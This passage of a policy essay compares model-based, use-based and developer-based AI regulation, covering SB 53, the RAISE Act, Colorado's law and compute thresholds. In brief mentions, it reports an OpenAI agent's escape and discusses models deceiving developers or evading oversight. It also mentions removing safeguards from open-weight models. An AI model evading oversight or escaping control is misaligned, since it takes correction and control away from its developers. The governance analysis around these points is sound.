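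A rule based on a product's contents is easier to check, since an inspector can open a server and find the chip, but the inspector won't find a model that answers from another country. A seller can also escape a test based on value by combining products instead of splitting them. Suppose a foreign-made server costs $300,000 and contains $100,000 worth of controlled American parts. Those parts make up 33 percent of its value, so American controls apply under the 25 percent rule. If the seller builds the server into a $500,000 machine that counts as a single product, the share falls to 20 percent and the rule no longer applies. A rule triggered by a single controlled part, such as the American entry for computers with advanced chips, does not have this weakness, but it applies equally to the hospital's server and one in a weapons laboratory.

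A catch-all control applies based on how a part will be used. It can cover a divided product, but only if a supplier knows what product its part will go into. If five suppliers each sell one part and none knows about the other four, the control may not apply to any of them.

Know-your-customer duties are meant to reduce that ignorance, but a supplier can check only what it can see. TSMC knew its customer, Sophgo, and the dispute is over who was next in the supply chain. Stronger duties could require a factory to compare each design with known restricted products, or a cloud company to check what its customers are running. Comparing designs would have helped in TSMC's case if Heim is right about the design. Checking what cloud customers run would expose many lawful customers' confidential work to the cloud company, and small customers would find it hardest to supply the records.

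Rules against circumvention can cover all five kinds of decomposition, but they leave some uncertainty about what they prohibit. American export regulations prohibit acting with intent to evade them, so the government needs evidence of what the company was trying to do. EU procurement law also applies to effects. A public buyer may not divide a purchase in a way that takes it outside the procurement rules unless there are objective reasons for the division.

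A test based on effects is easier to enforce, but engineers divide almost all software into modules, mostly so that they can repair one without breaking the others. The test therefore needs an exception for companies that had objective reasons for the split. A company could show, for example, that it sold the parser separately for years before it had a scorer. Neither version of the test should prohibit a chip that a designer has genuinely made slow enough to stay below a limit, since otherwise designers could not use the limit to determine what they may sell. If the slower chip is still too powerful, the government can lower the limit.

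Rules against splitting up a system are hard to apply to foundation models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself. A safety test of one model therefore cannot show that it is safe alongside every other model, and two developers could each meet their legal duties while their models contributed to the same harm. The law could require developers to test their models with other widely available tools, but not in every possible combination. The person who combines the models may be the only one who knows about it, so that person has to bear some of the legal responsibility.

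## Should foundation models be governed as components, by use or through their developers?

Legislators can regulate a foundation model itself, how people use it, or the company that develops it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws whose coverage depends on both the model and its developer. Colorado regulates AI that influences important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Congress is considering several bills that would go further, including one that would ban some AI systems because of what they can do.

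### The case for each approach

Supporters of regulating the model argue that its developer can deal with a dangerous ability once, before thousands of integrators build on it. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, took this approach in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest models. Supporters also argue that model rules place no new duties on a hospital or a bank merely because it uses a model.

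Wang and colleagues, who would regulate uses by default, object that a rule about a model with no particular purpose can set only shallow requirements. But rules on uses have limits too. A bank, for example, cannot tell whether the model it rents has a hidden tendency to deceive users, and making the bank responsible would not enable it to find out.

Rules on uses can also cover much harmless activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs and to services such as loans. It defined these decisions so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

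Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. They argue that some serious failures have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also connect two models that are harmless separately but dangerous together. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if the bank is badly run. A medicine, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time.

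Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This leaves out start-ups, and legislators can follow a few companies' budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

A developer rule also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, a developer has to know whether a fine-tuned version or an old model with new tools needs one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and report major decisions between those reports.

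A company could try to stay below the spending limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and few firms could plausibly hide a billion-dollar AI programme. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that developer rules would not then be enough, and admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Their proposal also leaves out narrow systems such as facial recognition, so in the police camera-search system it could cover the foundation model's developer but not the maker of the face-matching module.

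### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

The final version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It would have required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued a developer if its failure to meet these requirements caused such harm.

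Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

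Wiener replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left the developers of extremely powerful AI without binding rules. Newsom's point about small models was the stronger of his two criticisms. His point about the settings in which a model is used matters less for a bill about mass casualties, since a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous even if most of its customers use it to write letters.

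After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their conclusions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. A legislative analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047, with no particular standards for developers' safety plans. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026.

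The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has three main definitions:

- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers.
- A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to.
- A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

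SB 53 therefore kept the 10^26 figure but attached lighter duties to it. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

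Because each large developer writes its own framework, it can also weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is more than a theoretical concern according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which argues that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. (ARI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards.)

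### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

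The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer as SB 53. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to file a statement with the state identifying their main owners. The Department of Financial Services, which will run the scheme, can write further rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California's agency has no comparably broad power.

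In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to use this approach. Its law adds a mandatory independent third-party audit (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a large developer will no longer be the only judge of whether it follows its own framework.

### Colorado's rules on decisions

Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024 and replaced it on May 14, 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law covers automated decision-making technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Coverage doesn't depend on training compute, so the law can apply to a simple scoring program but not to an enormous model that writes software.

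Under Colorado's AI law, most duties fall on the company that uses the tool. A developer has to provide documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside the law, which exempts them if nobody advertises, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use.

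Suppose a personnel manager in Denver asks a general chatbot to choose the ten best of 200 job applications. If the chatbot's policy forbids this use, its developer probably has no duties under the Colorado law. The employer may still have duties because it intended to use the chatbot for a consequential decision, but the exemption makes this debatable. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the seller of a similar assistant could be responsible if it had set no clear limits on use.

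| Law | What brings a company under it | Start | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026, with some parts a year later | Yearly review of the definitions |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Independent audits |
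| Colorado SB 26-189 | AI that materially influences a consequential decision | January 1, 2027 | Duties mainly for the tool's user |

Colorado's start date is not completely certain. DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, though the state's draft rules of October 6 kept the date. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and the Chamber objected that businesses cannot plan around a non-binding promise.

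### How abilities become separate from training compute

The 10^26 threshold works best if the amount of computing used to train a model largely determines what it can do. Developers now have at least three ways to add abilities while adding little to the total counted toward the threshold.

One is distillation. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. The original model solved 8 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the fine-tuned model solved 15. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Even at the chips' full listed speed, that is about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Alibaba used to train the original.

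The second way is to let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. When the s1 model began to end its reasoning, the researchers' software made it continue, and its score rose from 15 to 17 out of 30. The gain was small, but it required no further training. OpenAI had made the same idea central to its o1 models in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini, the small version, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, even though it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming.

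The third is to add tools. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, and reported that it correctly answered 23.9 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools and 44.9 percent with tools such as web search. The model uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time, and its initial training covered 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight for each token, that training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the American threshold.

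These methods can also be combined. A developer could distil a small model, let it compute for an hour before answering, and run a hundred copies together, each with a web browser. SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing used to generate answers.

According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the June 2025 text of the New York act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. The amendments dropped this rule. It would not have covered the s1 model, because a few hours of chip time cost far less than $5 million.

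Deciding which computing to count toward a threshold is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer must include failed training runs, or the computing that another model used to write training examples. SB 53 does not mention either, while the European Commission's guidelines address both. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the examples. The total exceeds 10^26 only if the examples count, so two states with that threshold in their laws could disagree about whether the developer has crossed it.

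### Compute as a first filter

The main defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to identify the developers worth examining. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can see who is scaling up training by tracking the chips and other resources required, and can roughly predict how capable the resulting model will be. The burden then falls on a few large companies rather than on their users. Caputo also warns that this advantage is shrinking as developers rely less on ever-larger initial training runs.

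Training compute has two other advantages over a direct test of dangerous abilities. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but it may discover a dangerous ability only halfway through training or after release. A law that applied only once a developer had found such an ability would also discourage it from looking, whereas the duties under a compute threshold apply whatever the safety tests find.

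Distillation weakens the filter less if the stronger model that supplies the answers is above the threshold, because the law then covers at least that model's developer. This does not hold if the stronger model is also below the threshold or its developer is out of the law's reach.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour compute or revenue over measures of ability. The legislature would have to adopt any changes.

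A monetary test can correct some of the filter's mistakes. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal law for developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute figure regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The table applies this test, along with California's and Ball and Ramakrishnan's, to three invented companies.

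| Company | SB 53 | $1 billion research test | ARI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $40 million in revenue spends $300 million on training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered, but only by the lighter duties | Not covered | Covered |
| A retailer with $50 billion in revenue spends $3 billion on AI research, but its largest model took 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
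| A small firm spends $2 million to distil a model that matches last year's best | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The retailer's case supports a developer rule, because a company with that budget could exceed the threshold at any time and may already have abilities worth reporting. A law could cover both the start-up and the retailer if it applied to companies with either large spending or large training compute, instead of only those with both. No version of these tests would cover the small firm without also covering thousands of harmless ones.

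### Open weights, other companies' agents and internal models

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under SB 53, so a frontier developer has to release a transparency report at the same time. Once the weights are public, neither the developer nor the state can recall the copies. A criminal who removes the model's refusals uses little computing power and does not become a frontier developer. A rule on uses would still apply to that person, but someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to obey it. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest investing in defences for critical infrastructure, which would help whoever trained the model.

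With agents, the integrator may add the features that make a model dangerous. DWT explains that a company that only builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer in New York. The frontier laws impose no duties on such a company, even if it connects a rented model to a bank account, an email server and copies of itself. The model's developer has to manage the risks of its model, but the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A use rule covers the integrator or its customer when the agent affects a regulated decision. Colorado's law could therefore apply to an agent that mistakenly rejects a job applicant, but not to one that empties a company's bank account.

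Developer rules have a clear advantage for models that a company uses only internally. The EU AI Act's definitions exclude many of these models, and a law about hiring or lending doesn't cover a model that writes its developer's code. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. But a public report is due only when the developer gives a third party access, so people outside the government may not learn that an internal model exists.

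SB 53's incident rules are also narrower than they sound. Loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers therefore might not have to report an escape like the OpenAI agent's in the summer of 2026 if it injured nobody, even though it could be an early warning of something worse.

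ARI would apply its proposed standards to both internal and public models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider very long at the current pace of development.

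### The White House accord and the proposed ban

For now, the main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

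The accord is the simplest kind of developer rule because it applies to the companies that agreed to it and needs no threshold. It can cover Nvidia, which is known mainly for chips, without anyone deciding whether Nvidia's own models are large enough. But it does not cover a new developer until that developer signs, and breaking a voluntary commitment carries no statutory penalty. The government also puts pressure on companies in other ways. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

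The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would draw the line based on a system's capabilities. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, so that the government could act before anyone built a superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and the magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use.

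A capability threshold is based directly on the abilities people fear, and it does not become outdated when training gets cheaper. It would cover a small distilled model with a dangerous ability, which the compute and spending tests miss. But someone has to measure the ability, and researchers disagree about how to test for traits such as a tendency to deceive. Early signs of a dangerous ability are even harder to identify, because they may look much like ordinary useful abilities, such as skill at finding flaws in software.

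It may be easier to regulate what a developer does. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into them. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. An inspector could check whether people still approve each training run, although a developer and its regulator might disagree about how much attention counts as approval.

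### Combining the three approaches

The approaches suit different harms, so a legislature does not have to choose only one.

| Harm | Most useful rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A spy steals unreleased model weights | Security duties for the developer | Smaller developers may be exempt |
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Tests of the model before release | Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models |
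| An internal model evades its developer's oversight | Continuing supervision of the developer | The regulator depends on what the company records |
| A hiring tool ranks women lower than men | Testing and appeal rights for that use | Staff may use a general chatbot without telling anyone |

Some duplication arises because several states have nearly the same law. A developer releasing one model may owe a transparency report in California, New York and Illinois, but can put the required information in one document. Incident reporting is less convenient because a report on the same event may be due in New York within 72 hours and in California within 15 days. Both states can accept reports under an equivalent federal standard if Congress or a federal agency creates one. ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy state requirements that are no stricter, while leaving states free to demand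 more.

Duties for developers and for users overlap less than they appear to. A model developer that also sells a hiring tool has to assess catastrophic risk under SB 53 and document the tool under Colorado's law, but testing for weapons knowledge does not measure bias against older applicants. Legislators would cause costly duplication if they required a test at the wrong stage. A thousand companies might build hiring tools on the same model, and requiring each of them to test it for weapons knowledge would repeat much the same work a thousand times. The model's developer could not test all thousand tools for bias, because the results depend on the instructions and data that each company adds.
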